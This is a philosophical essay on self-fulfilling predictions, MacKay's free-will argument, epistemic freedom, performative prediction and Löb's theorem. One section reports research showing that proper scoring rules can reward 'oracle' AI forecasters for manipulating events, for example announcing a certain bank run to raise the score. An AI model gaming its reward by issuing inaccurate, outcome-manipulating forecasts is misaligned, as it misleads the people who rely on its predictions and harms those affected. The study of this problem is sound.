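Coghill offers a counterexample close to Hasker's. An observer studies Ann's brain, finds a statement that she will believe if she hears it, and tells it to her. She believes it. Coghill agrees that she is correct to believe it and that, as a matter of logic, she would not be incorrect to disbelieve it. But she is unable to disbelieve it. He concludes that MacKay conflated what a person would be correct to believe with what they are able to believe.

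The distinction matters, but the example does not show that the prediction binds Ann. Someone with a phobia may be unable to stop believing that a harmless spider is dangerous, even though they would be right to stop. Ann may also be unable to believe a description because it is too long to read, yet be wrong to reject it if it is true whether or not she believes it. So being unable to disbelieve a prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction to bind.

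The example does count against another part of MacKay's position. According to Coghill, MacKay's definition of a free decision required that the person could falsify any prediction of it that they knew. Ann cannot falsify this prediction if the laws of nature ensure that she believes it. MacKay's two-part test does not help him here, because a prediction can fail to bind her even when she cannot falsify it.

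Coghill goes further and says that she cannot disbelieve the prediction without contradiction. This is too strong. It would be contradictory to suppose both that the observer has correctly predicted her belief and that she doesn't have it, but her disbelief alone involves no contradiction. The state of her brain, together with the laws of nature, prevents her from disbelieving the prediction.

### The charge of a modal fallacy

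Coghill accuses MacKay of a similar mistake, the modal fallacy, which is treating something as necessary when only its connection with something else is necessary. For example, it is necessarily true that if Ann is a widow, she has been married. It doesn't follow that if she is a widow, she had to marry, since she could have stayed single.

Let B be the brain state the observers find, and A the act they predict from it. If determinism is true and the observers have the laws right, "if B, then A" holds necessarily, at least in every possible world with those laws. (A possible world is a way things might have been.) It does not follow that A is necessary, because Ann's brain might have been in some other state. In symbols, determinism gives □(B → A), where □ means "necessarily", but not B → □A.

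MacKay said that Ann's act was inevitable for the observers but not for her. Coghill replies that if "inevitable" means "necessary", the act is not inevitable for anyone, and that the conditional "if B, then A" holds for everyone, including Ann. She can agree that anyone whose brain was in state B would do A. Coghill thinks Hasker nearly identified this flaw in MacKay's argument.

He is right about MacKay's use of "inevitable". Observers who know that Ann's brain is in state B can conclude that she will have tea, but not that she would have had tea whatever state her brain was in.

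The charge does not affect the proof by cases, however, because that proof includes no claim that an act or a belief is necessary. It consists of checking whether a description would be true if Ann believed it and whether it would be true if she didn't. A prediction can also pass the test without being necessary. There are possible worlds without a moon, so no eclipse is necessary, but someone who rejects a correct eclipse forecast is still mistaken.

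### Repairing the argument with possible worlds

Coghill proposes a new version of MacKay's argument that compares two possible worlds. In one, the observers keep their findings to themselves. Ann's brain is in state B, so she does A, and Coghill says this outcome is inevitable for everyone in that world, including her. In the other world, the observers tell her their findings. Her brain is then no longer in state B, so nobody can use "if B, then A" to predict what she will do. He concludes that both A and not-A are possible in that world, and that her future there is open.

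This version has the advantage of not needing relative truth. Coghill can say that the prediction is true no matter who considers it in the world where the observers keep quiet, and that the world where they tell Ann is a different one.

But his conclusion about that second world does not follow. If Ann's brain is not in state B, we cannot infer from "if B, then A" what she will do, or that two outcomes are possible. Her brain is in some other state, B′, and if determinism is true, the laws allow only one outcome from B′ as well.

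Coghill says that his version preserves determinism in all the relevant worlds, but also that indeterminism holds in the world where the observers tell Ann. He could reconcile these claims by taking the second to mean only that her act is open relative to the old description. That is true, but it would also be true if the observers had lost their notes and told her nothing.

A more successful repair would split the world where Ann hears the prediction into one where she believes it and one where she rejects it. These correspond to f and d. A prediction binds her if it is true in both.

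| Prediction | Ann never hears it | She hears and believes it | She hears and rejects it | Does it bind her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the observers' original description of her brain | true | false | false | no |
| a compensated description of her brain | false | true | false | no |
| "You will not believe this prediction" | true | false | true | no |
| a prediction of an act she will do in any case | true | true | true | yes |

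This version avoids the modal fallacy because it compares particular worlds without claiming that anything is true in all of them. It also makes clear that an accurate description of Ann's brain still exists after the observers have spoken to her. If she believes the compensated description, it is accurate, and if she rejects it, a different description is accurate.

This argument does not show that her act is open in either of the worlds where she hears the prediction. An observer who works out her brain state after she has read the slip can predict what she will drink, provided he doesn't tell her his prediction.

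## Does this leave a fully determined person free?

MacKay thought that a fully determined person is still free. He argued that Ann's choice is up to her even if her brain is as mechanical as a clock, because no complete description of her brain binds her before she chooses. He was answering people who believed that science had ruled out free choice. Coghill mentions the American lawyer Clarence Darrow and the French biologist Jacques Monod, who used the idea that biology determines behaviour to suggest that people are neither free nor morally responsible.

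### MacKay's conditions and his inference

MacKay distinguished two kinds of freedom. "Freedom of caprice" would mean that nobody could predict what a person does, and he thought this asked for too much. He defended "free agency", in which the outcome of a decision is up to the person who makes it. His book *The Clockwork Image*, which Coghill quotes, gives conditions that come to this:

- Nobody will make the decision unless Ann does.
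- She is in a position to make it.
- There is no complete specification of the outcome that she would be correct to accept as inevitable, and unable to falsify, if she knew it.

Coghill splits the last condition in two, and so reads MacKay as requiring that Ann could falsify any prediction of her decision. MacKay's wording is less strict. It allows a compensated prediction that the laws of nature ensure she will believe, because that prediction still does not bind her.

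The inference to freedom then goes as follows.

1. Suppose Ann's brain is deterministic, and observers who know its state can work out that she will have tea.
2. Their description does not allow for her hearing it. If they told her, it would no longer be accurate.
3. They could give her a compensated description instead, but she would not be wrong to reject it.
4. So no complete description of her brain binds her.
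5. So no prediction of her choice binds her until she has made up her mind.
6. So if she is in a position to choose, and nobody will choose for her, she is free.

The proof by cases supports the claim about brain descriptions, but the claim about choices needs the extra premise that what Ann drinks depends on whether she believes the prediction. Even with that premise, she is free only if MacKay's conditions are the right conditions for freedom.

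In 1972 J. McDermott criticised MacKay's argument in a paper whose title suggested that I am free because I don't yet know what I am going to do. MacKay did not mean that Ann is free because she is ignorant. Norman corrects the title's suggestion to "I am free because I know that I have not yet decided". MacKay had written in 1960 that for the person concerned, "choosing is not something to be observed or predicted, but to be done".

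This is a good description of making a choice. Ann can't find out what to drink by reading a compensated slip, because she still has to decide whether to go along with it. But a determinist can agree with this and add that the laws of nature settle how her deliberation will end.

### What determinism already fixes

In a determined world, Ann was going to take only one of the two attitudes MacKay's test compares. If she was going to believe the description, she could have rejected it only if the past or the laws of nature had been different.

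The philosopher C. Stephen Evans raised this point in 1979. As Coghill quotes him, Evans granted that a change in someone's beliefs or desires would change their behaviour, but added that "whether the change will occur is in fact determined". Coghill replies that MacKay denied this, because MacKay held that telling people a prediction makes the outcome open. But MacKay had assumed determinism for the sake of argument, and under that assumption telling Ann something is determined like any other physical event.

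MacKay accepted most of what Evans needed. In 1971 he allowed distant observers a secret prediction that Ann has no power to falsify, and it covers what she will believe at the time as well as what she will choose. He did not regard this as a concession, and cited passages from his 1960 paper and a 1967 lecture where he had already said much the same.

It still has a drawback. Imagine that the observers seal a note in an envelope at 11:58: "At noon Ann will believe the description we are about to show her, and then she will have tea." Nothing she does will prove them wrong. MacKay could say that she might have falsified the note if she had known what was in it. But the observers can also foresee that she won't know, so she would have this power only in circumstances that the laws rule out.

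Many compatibilists are content with powers of this kind. On one traditional view, Ann could have had coffee provided that she would have had it if she had wanted to. Someone who accepts this view does not need MacKay's argument, because on this view Ann is free to have coffee even if a prediction that she will have tea binds her.

Someone who rejects it will not find MacKay's argument much help either. Coghill's survey of the debate includes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Roughly, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us. This argument doesn't involve anyone making or believing a prediction, so proving that Ann may reject a description of her brain does not answer it.

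### Persons, brains and levels of description

MacKay answered that determinism applies to brains, and brains don't make choices. In a discussion that Norman recounts, someone compared his view with that of the ancient Stoics, who held that a falling stone, if it could think, would believe it was falling of its own free will. MacKay protested that outside observers can show only that his bodily processes are determined, not that he is, and he later said that "it is not brains but persons who choose".

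This is reasonable as a point about language, since we say that Ann ordered tea, not that her brain did. But MacKay also assumed that her beliefs and decisions cannot change without a change in her brain. So if the laws allow her brain to reach only one state by noon, she can reach only one decision by then.

The philosopher Christian List has tried to avoid this by pointing out that many different brain states can count as the same state of a person. Suppose there are three slightly different physical states in all of which Ann is undecided between tea and coffee. Each has only one possible outcome, but one leads to tea and another to coffee. Described only as an undecided person, Ann could choose either, even though the physics is deterministic.

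Coghill objects that once Ann is in one of the three physical states, she cannot choose the other drink without violating the physical laws. His objection shows that both drinks are possible only relative to a description that leaves out some facts about her. List could reply that we always leave out such facts when we say what people can do. If so, the dispute is about what "can" means, and it would be the same if nobody had tried to tell Ann a prediction.

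### Unpredictability without freedom, and freedom without unpredictability

Rummens and Cuypers think that MacKay, like most people in the debate, wrongly assumed that free action is directly connected with unpredictability. They also think that Landsberg and Evans, and the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum in "Free Will and Laws of Human Behavior" (1971), convincingly showed that MacKay had failed to reconcile freedom with determinism. Takács cites Grünbaum for the idea that we may feel free because there is an objective limit on how much we can know at any moment. That could explain why Ann feels free, but MacKay wanted to show that she was right to feel free.

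Rummens and Cuypers report that Ted Honderich, in *A Theory of Determinism* (1988), called an event conditionally predictable if someone could predict it given knowledge that is logically possible to have, even if the laws of nature prevent anyone from having it. Honderich argued that determinism implies predictability. Rummens and Cuypers reply that his arguments apply only to a predictor outside the universe. Their reply limits what he showed about predictors who have to reveal their predictions, but it doesn't help MacKay, because a determined choice would still be predictable in Honderich's sense even if no prediction of it could bind Ann.

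A simple machine can also meet MacKay's condition on descriptions. One example is a device that stores a single digit, which becomes 1 if the device accepts the statement it receives and 0 if it rejects the statement. By the proof by cases, neither "The digit is 1" nor "The digit is 0" can bind the device, but we would not hold it responsible for anything.

MacKay could say that the device doesn't make decisions, and so fails his other conditions. That seems right. But then Ann's ability to understand her options and decide between them is what distinguishes her from the device, and compatibilists usually explain freedom by that ability anyway.

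Freedom also doesn't require unpredictability. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone predicting that I will help my neighbour repair a shed tomorrow. If I have no good reason not to help, it is implausible that I am less free because the prediction fits my character. MacKay's condition seems to give the wrong result here. If I would help whether or not I believed the prediction, I would be correct to believe it and wrong to reject it. The prediction therefore seems to count as a specification that I must accept as inevitable, so under MacKay's condition I would not be free, even though I am doing exactly what I think best.

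In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman took this further with a "book of life", a complete and correct account of a man's life that stays correct even when he reads it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist in some universe, but dismiss it as a quirky exception, because every equation of the form P = f(P) that arises from reading it would need a solution. However unlikely the book is, its reader might agree with everything it predicts he will do, and it would be odd if reading it took away his freedom.

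### Take-it-or-leave-it control

Rummens and Cuypers make a weaker claim than MacKay's. They say that even in a deterministic universe, people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. The contrapredictive program always does the opposite of what is predicted, which gives the equation P = not-P, and this has no solution. A fatalist always does what is predicted. People are usually somewhere in between, and reject a prediction only when they also learn of a good enough reason to.

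One such reason is manipulation. Suppose a café owner tells Ann that she will choose the most expensive tea, and she discovers that he says this to every customer because it increases sales. She may order coffee out of annoyance. Or she may learn that the prediction relies on a biological or social influence on her preferences, decide that the preference isn't really hers, and stop acting on it. In both cases a deterministic process in her brain could produce the response.

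This kind of control distinguishes cases that MacKay's test treats alike. Suppose one man always helps his neighbour and another is so addicted to a drug that he will take it whatever anyone tells him. Predictions of their behaviour bind both men, because the predictions are true whether or not the men believe them. But the helper would stay at home if he learned that the neighbour was using the shed to store stolen goods, while the addict would take the drug however good his reasons for refusing it. Rummens and Cuypers allow for this difference, noting that whether someone can override an urge depends on how the relevant brain mechanisms are connected, which is an empirical question.

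This control alone does not make anyone responsible. We could add a line to the contrapredictive program so that it reverses a prediction only when the predictor has admitted trying to manipulate the program. It would then respond to the admission without understanding why manipulation is objectionable. An account of responsibility would have to say which reasons a person must be able to recognise and act on, and what makes the process that responds to those reasons the person's own. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that their idea might fit into the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which responsibility depends on responding to reasons.

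An account of responsibility based on how people respond to predictions would also have to cover acts that nobody predicted, or whose prediction the person never heard, which include most wrongdoing. A thief is responsible even if nobody told him beforehand that he would steal. Responding to predictions may be only one example of a more general ability to respond to reasons, but then people are responsible because of the general ability.

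Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that take-it-or-leave-it control is an essential part of free agency. They connect it with what Fischer calls guidance control, which does not require that the person could really have done something else. Incompatibilists generally require regulative control, meaning that more than one course of action is genuinely open. Take-it-or-leave-it control doesn't provide this, since the person's mechanisms and circumstances determine whether they take or leave the prediction.

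### Does failed self-prediction refute determinism?

Takács uses the paradox to argue against "scientific determinism", which she defines, following Popper, as the doctrine that someone inside the universe could, in principle, calculate every event in advance. She takes a free act to be one that no predictor could calculate beforehand, so free will is possible only if scientific determinism is false. Her argument against scientific determinism concerns people who predict themselves.

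Her example is a man called Peter, whose computer has a full description of his brain, S, and the laws of nature, L. Together these imply a prediction P about what he will decide later. But when Peter reads P on the monitor, his brain changes. The premises must now include his knowledge of P, and they may imply a different decision, P′. Reading P′ would change his brain again, so he never has a prediction based on the current state of his brain.

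The argument has a logical gap. If L and S imply P, they still imply it after we add another true premise. If Peter reads P and does something else, then P did not follow from L and S. Either S left out some of the facts that led to his reading the monitor, or the computer made a mistake. A computer that allowed for his reading the prediction would need to find a fixed point. Sometimes there is none, but that doesn't show that Peter can never correctly predict himself.

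Refuting scientific determinism also does not refute ordinary determinism, because a deterministic universe may contain events that nobody inside it can predict. Takács sets this weaker doctrine aside because she thinks it is trivially true, since in a universe that never repeats itself we can always make up a rule that links each event to whatever followed it. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this problem by requiring the link to be a law of nature, though they don't say what makes something a law. That requirement makes ordinary determinism a substantial claim, and the Consequence Argument uses this version of it.

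Takács says that the paradox does little to advance our understanding of free will, and that eliminating scientific determinism only removes an obstacle. She also points out that pure chance, such as quantum mechanics might supply, would not make anyone free either.

### What "bind" means here

The word "bind" makes MacKay's result sound more like freedom than it is. A prediction that binds Ann makes one attitude mistaken without preventing her from taking it, much as a promise makes it wrong to do certain things without making them impossible. It doesn't bind her the way a rope would, by preventing her from moving.

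In the 1970 paper that defined unconditional assent as a logical commitment, MacKay allowed that human actions might be explicable afterwards and predictable by observers who take no part in them, but denied that they would all be "determinate in the metaphysical sense". A fact about what Ann is committed to believing cannot support that denial, because she could have no commitment to believe a prediction and still be unable to act differently.

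A person can therefore act freely even when he is bound to accept a prediction of what he will do, as the man who helps with the shed does. He can also act unfreely without being bound in this way. The addict takes the drug even though he is not bound to accept any complete description of his brain.

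## What decides between several predictions that would each come true?

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be more. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that candidate A will get a share p of the vote. Each voter imagines asking three people at random from an electorate that splits as forecast, and votes the way most of the three would. All three support A with probability p³, and exactly two do with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives A's share when voters believe the forecast:

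f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

An accurate forecast p must satisfy 3p² − 2p³ = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the accurate forecasts are 0%, 50% and 100%. If A would get 45% from voters who ignored the newspaper, all three forecasts are self-fulfilling and none binds the electorate.

The middle forecast, 50%, is unstable. A pollster who starts at 51% and keeps correcting for the effect of publication gets 51.5%, then 52.2%, 53.4% and 55.0%, and ends up near 100%. One who starts at 49% ends up near 0%. But 50% is no worse as a forecast to publish once. If the newspaper misprints it as 51%, the forecast is wrong by half a point, whereas misprinting 100% as 99% makes it wrong by almost a full point. All three forecasts are exactly right if printed correctly, so accuracy gives the pollster no reason to prefer one.

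Several accurate forecasts can exist only if publication has a strong effect. Between two fixed points, the result must rise by as much as the forecast, which means the response has an average slope of 1. The election described earlier could have only one accurate forecast, because each extra point in the forecast added just 0.3 points to the result. Real polls probably have too little influence to make several forecasts accurate, but a rumour about a bank may have enough.

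### Beliefs about one's own next act

If Ann goes along with any slip she believes, there are two fixed points, tea and coffee. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), the philosopher David Velleman argued that people are often in this position without anyone handing them a slip, because their beliefs about what they are about to do help cause them to do it.

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates Velleman's view with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. She has some motivation to do each. On Velleman's view, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it, and this gives her an extra motive to do what she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, the extra motive may be enough to make her stay up, and the same is true of going to bed. For Velleman, her decision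 is a belief of this kind, provided she recognises it as self-fulfilling.

Tamsin can therefore believe that she will stay up or that she will go to bed, and be right either way. Velleman called this epistemic freedom. It has limits, since believing that she will go to bed won't get her there if someone has glued her to her armchair. But he thought she could have this freedom even when her evidence conclusively shows what she will do. He compared her to a doctor who knows where a nurse will take a patient. If the doctor had predicted somewhere else, within reason, he would still have been right, because his prediction would have changed where the nurse went.

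MacKay's argument required only one description that a person could reject without error. Velleman's requires at least two incompatible beliefs that would each be accurate if held, but he drew a more modest conclusion from it. In his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between two ways the future can be open. It is metaphysically open if the present and the laws of nature leave more than one outcome possible. It is epistemically open if there is no one way we must describe it to be correct. Tamsin's future may be only epistemically open. Velleman thought we mistake our licence to believe different things about what we will do for a real possibility of doing different things, so his account explains why Tamsin feels free even if determinism leaves her only one possible act.

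Fernandes objects that a self-fulfilling belief is justified only after Tamsin has formed it, if at all, and that this doesn't justify forming it. She thinks Velleman's account tacitly assumes an ability to believe things at will and doesn't explain it. She finds an alternative that draws on Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan more promising. On that view, people feel free while deliberating partly because they don't yet know what they will decide.

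This seems a better description of Tamsin. Her reasons, such as how tired she is and how good the book is, are reasons for doing something. Once she decides, she knows what she will do, so she never has to choose between two beliefs. Choosing between beliefs is harder to avoid when the outcome depends on what a person believes but isn't something they can simply decide to do.

### Can evidence favour one belief over another?

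The philosopher Hilary Greaves described two such cases in 2013. In Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers people who don't expect to be promoted, so her chance of promotion is one minus her confidence that she will get it.

Promotion has a single fixed point, at 50%, as does the case where Ann reverses every probability she hears. In Leap, every degree of confidence is a fixed point, so Bob would be equally right to be 10% or 90% confident. He might learn from watching other people jump that his chance of success will match his confidence, but not how confident to be.

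He might try to choose the most accurate belief. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and measure his error by the square of the difference between his confidence, x, and the outcome. His expected error is then

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This is largest at 50% and falls to zero at both 0% and 100%. So he is most accurate when he is certain, but accuracy gives him no reason to choose certainty of success over certainty of failure.

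Choosing beliefs for their accuracy can also lead to absurd results, as another of Greaves's cases shows. Emily can see a child on the grass, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child on the grass, all ten will come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each has only an even chance of coming out. She could therefore make her beliefs about the ten children perfectly accurate by being wrong about the one on the grass. Her beliefs would be more accurate overall, but it hardly seems rational for her to deny what she can see.

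Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, distinguishes between acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Usually someone can't show that a belief would be true without showing that the thing believed is true. Self-fulfilling beliefs are an exception. For example, Bob can show that he would be right if he were certain of success, and also if he were certain of failure, without showing which will happen. Antill concludes that if the aim of belief is to determine whether something is true, Bob is neither permitted nor able to settle the matter by believing whatever suits him.

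Antill's distinction matches the earlier one between a description and the conditional claim that the description will be accurate if believed. Bob's evidence about jumping supports only the conditional claim.

*Doxastic permissiveness and the promise of truth* (Drake 2017) describes a case where someone has equal reason to believe a claim and its opposite, but nothing requires them to suspend judgement, and no attitude seems to be the only rational one. This goes against the common view that such a person should suspend judgement. Leap gives some support to Drake's position. If Bob tries to be neutral by settling on 50%, he will be right, but he would be just as right at any other figure, and he will have an even chance of falling.

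Evidence about Bob himself could single out one figure. If he knows that he always ends up 20% confident before a jump, he has good reason to expect that his confidence, and so his chance, will be 20% this time. But this evidence favours 20% only by showing what he is likely to believe. It doesn't show that he would be mistaken if he became more confident, so 20% still doesn't bind him. (Whether a logical proof could do what evidence cannot is a separate question, raised by Löb's theorem.)

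Bob has an excellent practical reason to be confident. He can act on it by asking a friend for encouragement, which would make him more confident without giving him evidence for that confidence.

### Retraining on data the model has influenced

A forecaster who can't work out the response function in advance can publish a forecast, see what happens and adjust the next one. Companies do something similar when they retrain statistical models on recent data. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues studied this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which predates the work of the same title that reproduces Simon's drawing. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

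In this framework, a model's settings, θ, determine the data that people generate once the model is in use. Retraining means finding the settings that would have made the smallest errors on the latest data, using those settings, collecting new data and starting again. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that retraining gives back the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it makes the smallest errors on the data that results from its own use.

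These two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In a simplified version with invented numbers, forecasting heads with probability p makes the actual chance of heads 0.60 + 0.20p. If the first forecast is 70%, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where forecast and chance agree. The expected squared error there is 0.1875.

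A forecast of 83.3% has a smaller error, 0.1833, even though the chance of heads is then only 76.7%. Overstating the chance makes heads more likely, and a coin that lands the same way more often is easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than the inaccurate figure adds to it. So the stable model doesn't have the smallest errors, but it is better for anyone who wants to know the chance of heads.

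Retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the condition as ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes slightly, and γ measures how sharply the loss, the error being minimised, curves upwards around the best model for given data. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. When the condition holds, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

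Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under similar conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for retrained language models and traces the subject back to the 1954 papers and to Morgenstern.

When there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which one retraining reaches. In the election with three accurate forecasts, an arbitrary first guess would determine who wins.

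### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

Another possibility is to let the forecaster choose what to report and pay them using a scoring rule, which sets the payment according to the forecast and what then happens. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters maximize their expected payment only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Most work on these rules assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an explicit statement of this assumption from 1956.

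*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when predictions can influence events, proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating those events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem more generally. It focused on "oracle" AI systems, which would make predictions without pursuing goals of their own, but its results apply equally to human forecasters. It defines a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

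In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table uses the quadratic rule, a common strictly proper scoring rule. The score is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities.

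| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Honest reports of 10% and 90% score equally, so the rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a sound bank to a ruined one. But the forecaster can get a higher score than either by announcing that a run is certain. That report is inaccurate, and it makes a run more likely than any honest report would.

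The same mismatch can occur in cases other than the bank and under rules other than the quadratic one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the forecast has a weak effect and there is only one fixed point, yet the highest-scoring report isn't that fixed point. They also showed that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps where it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

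They found that, with two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the reported probability of either outcome differs from the actual one by at most half the maximum slope of the response. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the actual probability by at most 0.2 points, the forecast can be wrong by at most 10 points. The coin forecast of 83.3% is wrong by 6.7 points.

In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line responses, the worst errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random responses with five possible outcomes, of which 948 finished running. On average, the highest-scoring report was 0.10 away from the actual probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point, with each distance combining the errors for all five outcomes. Substantial errors are therefore common in simple models, but the simulations did not measure how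 common they are among real forecasters.

With two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on the forecast's influence. However, the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds, and a few cents near one half. They proved that any rule that keeps the error very small has this drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as we like. When the forecast's influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

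Even the specially designed rule doesn't solve the problem of several fixed points. It leads the forecaster to report approximately the highest or lowest one, so in the bank example the rule's design could determine whether the bank is likely to fail.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to influence events. A training procedure can score each new report against the probabilities that the previous report produced, treating those probabilities as given. The forecaster then cannot improve its score by shifting them, and if the reports converge, they converge to a fixed point. A prediction market has a similar effect when each trader has little influence on the price. Neither method selects the fixed point with the best consequences. In the bank example, repeated scoring leads to 10% if the initial report is 59%, and to 90% if it is 61%.

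### When the influence is strong

There can be several fixed points only when predictions strongly influence outcomes, and retraining is then no longer guaranteed to converge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can already fail to converge when the ratio εβ/γ equals 1. Just above 1, finding a stable model becomes PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. Finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem is a standard example. A different retraining method is therefore unlikely to remove the difficulty. When the forecast is a single number and the response to it is known and continuous, the forecaster can still find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the range in which the gap between result and forecast changes sign, but this shortcut isn't available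 for models with many settings.

Sometimes no single stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore considers mixtures, in which the predictor picks a model at random each time. A mixture is approximately stable if, on average, no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture produced.

For example, no single announcement is accurate for the Ann who has tea only when the announced probability of tea is below 75%. Suppose the predictor chooses at random, announcing 74% three quarters of the time and 75% the rest. Ann then has tea three quarters of the time, and the average squared error is about 0.191, only slightly worse than the 0.1875 that announcing 75% every time would have given on the same choices. The announcements are about right on average, but each one is still badly wrong, because Ann always has tea after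 hearing 74% and never after hearing 75%, so a mixture doesn't give her a self-fulfilling prediction.

A forecaster can avoid choosing between fixed points by publishing a conditional forecast. A bank's analyst could estimate the chance of default at each interest rate, instead of giving one figure that affects the rate. If the analyst's figures influence borrowers only through the rate, publishing them doesn't make them false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* develops this approach and scoring rules for it.

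The forecaster in the bank-run example could likewise tell the editor privately that printing 10% would make the chance of a run 10% and printing 90% would make it 90%. Both statements are true whichever figure the editor prints. The editor can then choose 10% because fewer people would lose their savings, which is a reason to publish that forecast but not evidence that it is true.

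## Can logical proof force a self-fulfilling belief on a reasoner?

Bob could not use evidence to decide how confident to be before his jump, because any degree of confidence would have been accurate once he had it. But for some reasoners, accepting that a belief would come true if they held it is enough to make them hold it. This follows from a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. If a reasoner of a certain kind can prove "if I can prove p, then p is true", it can also prove p.

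The theorem looks like a counterexample to the claim that self-fulfilling predictions do not bind the agents they describe. Ann could accept a proof that a description would be accurate if she believed it and still reject the description, but a reasoner of Löb's kind could not.

The logician Raymond Smullyan turns the theorem into a story about belief in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*. A man with rheumatism is thinking of trying the mineral baths on an island. His doctor, whom he trusts completely, says the cure is largely psychological and will work if he believes it will. The man takes the cure and then starts to worry, because he has no evidence that it will work or that he will ever believe it will.

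Every native of the island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells the man that if he ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. The man thinks this over and becomes convinced that the cure will work, and if the doctor was right, it does.

### What the reasoner must be like

Smullyan calls the man a reasoner of type 4. Let Bp mean that the reasoner believes p, now or at some later time, and let → mean "if … then". A reasoner of type 4 meets five conditions:

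- He believes every tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
- If he believes p and believes p → q, he also believes q.
- He believes that his beliefs follow the rule just given. For any p and q, he believes that if Bp and B(p → q), then Bq.
- If he believes p, he also believes Bp.
- He believes Bp → BBp, so he is aware that he notices his own beliefs.

The argument also needs a statement that refers to the man's own belief in it, and the native's statement leads to one. Let k be "the native is a knight" and C be "the cure will work". The native said Bk → C, so k is true exactly when Bk → C is true. The natives don't have to be knights and knaves, as long as the man believes they are.

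Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if he has a statement of this kind for every C. Such a reasoner doesn't need to meet a native to get one. Arithmetic also contains these statements, with B meaning "is provable", and logicians build them with the same trick that lets a program print its own text.

### The derivation

The man believes each of the following lines.

1. k → (Bk → C). If the native is a knight, what he said is true.
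2. Bk → B(Bk → C). If I ever believe he is a knight, I will believe what he said.
3. Bk → BBk. If I ever believe he is a knight, I will also believe that I believe it.
4. Bk → BC. By lines 2 and 3, I would then believe both Bk → C and Bk, and so I would believe C.
5. BC → C. The doctor told me this.
6. Bk → C. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. k. Line 6 is exactly what the native said, so he is a knight.
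8. Bk. I have just come to believe line 7.
9. C. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

In the first six lines, the man only works out what would follow if he came to believe the native. Line 6 is the native's own statement, so the man now has a reason to believe him.

Löb's theorem also answers a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had constructed a sentence that amounts to "I am provable". The sentence seemed equally likely to be true and provable or false and unprovable, but Löb showed that it is provable. The corresponding prediction for Ann is "You will believe this prediction". If she were a reflexive reasoner of type 4, she would believe it.

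### Does the proof make the belief binding?

Suppose the cure fails for anyone who doesn't believe in it. A patient who never believes in it is then right not to, so "the cure will work" fails the second half of MacKay's test. The theorem shows instead that this patient cannot consistently reject the prediction, given what he already accepts.

The patient is committed to the prediction in the sense of MacKay's 1970 definition, as Ann was if she accepted the laws of nature and the scan of her brain. But he needs a much weaker premise than she did, that the prediction will be accurate if he believes it. Ann can accept that premise and reject the prediction without contradicting herself only because she is not a reflexive reasoner of type 4.

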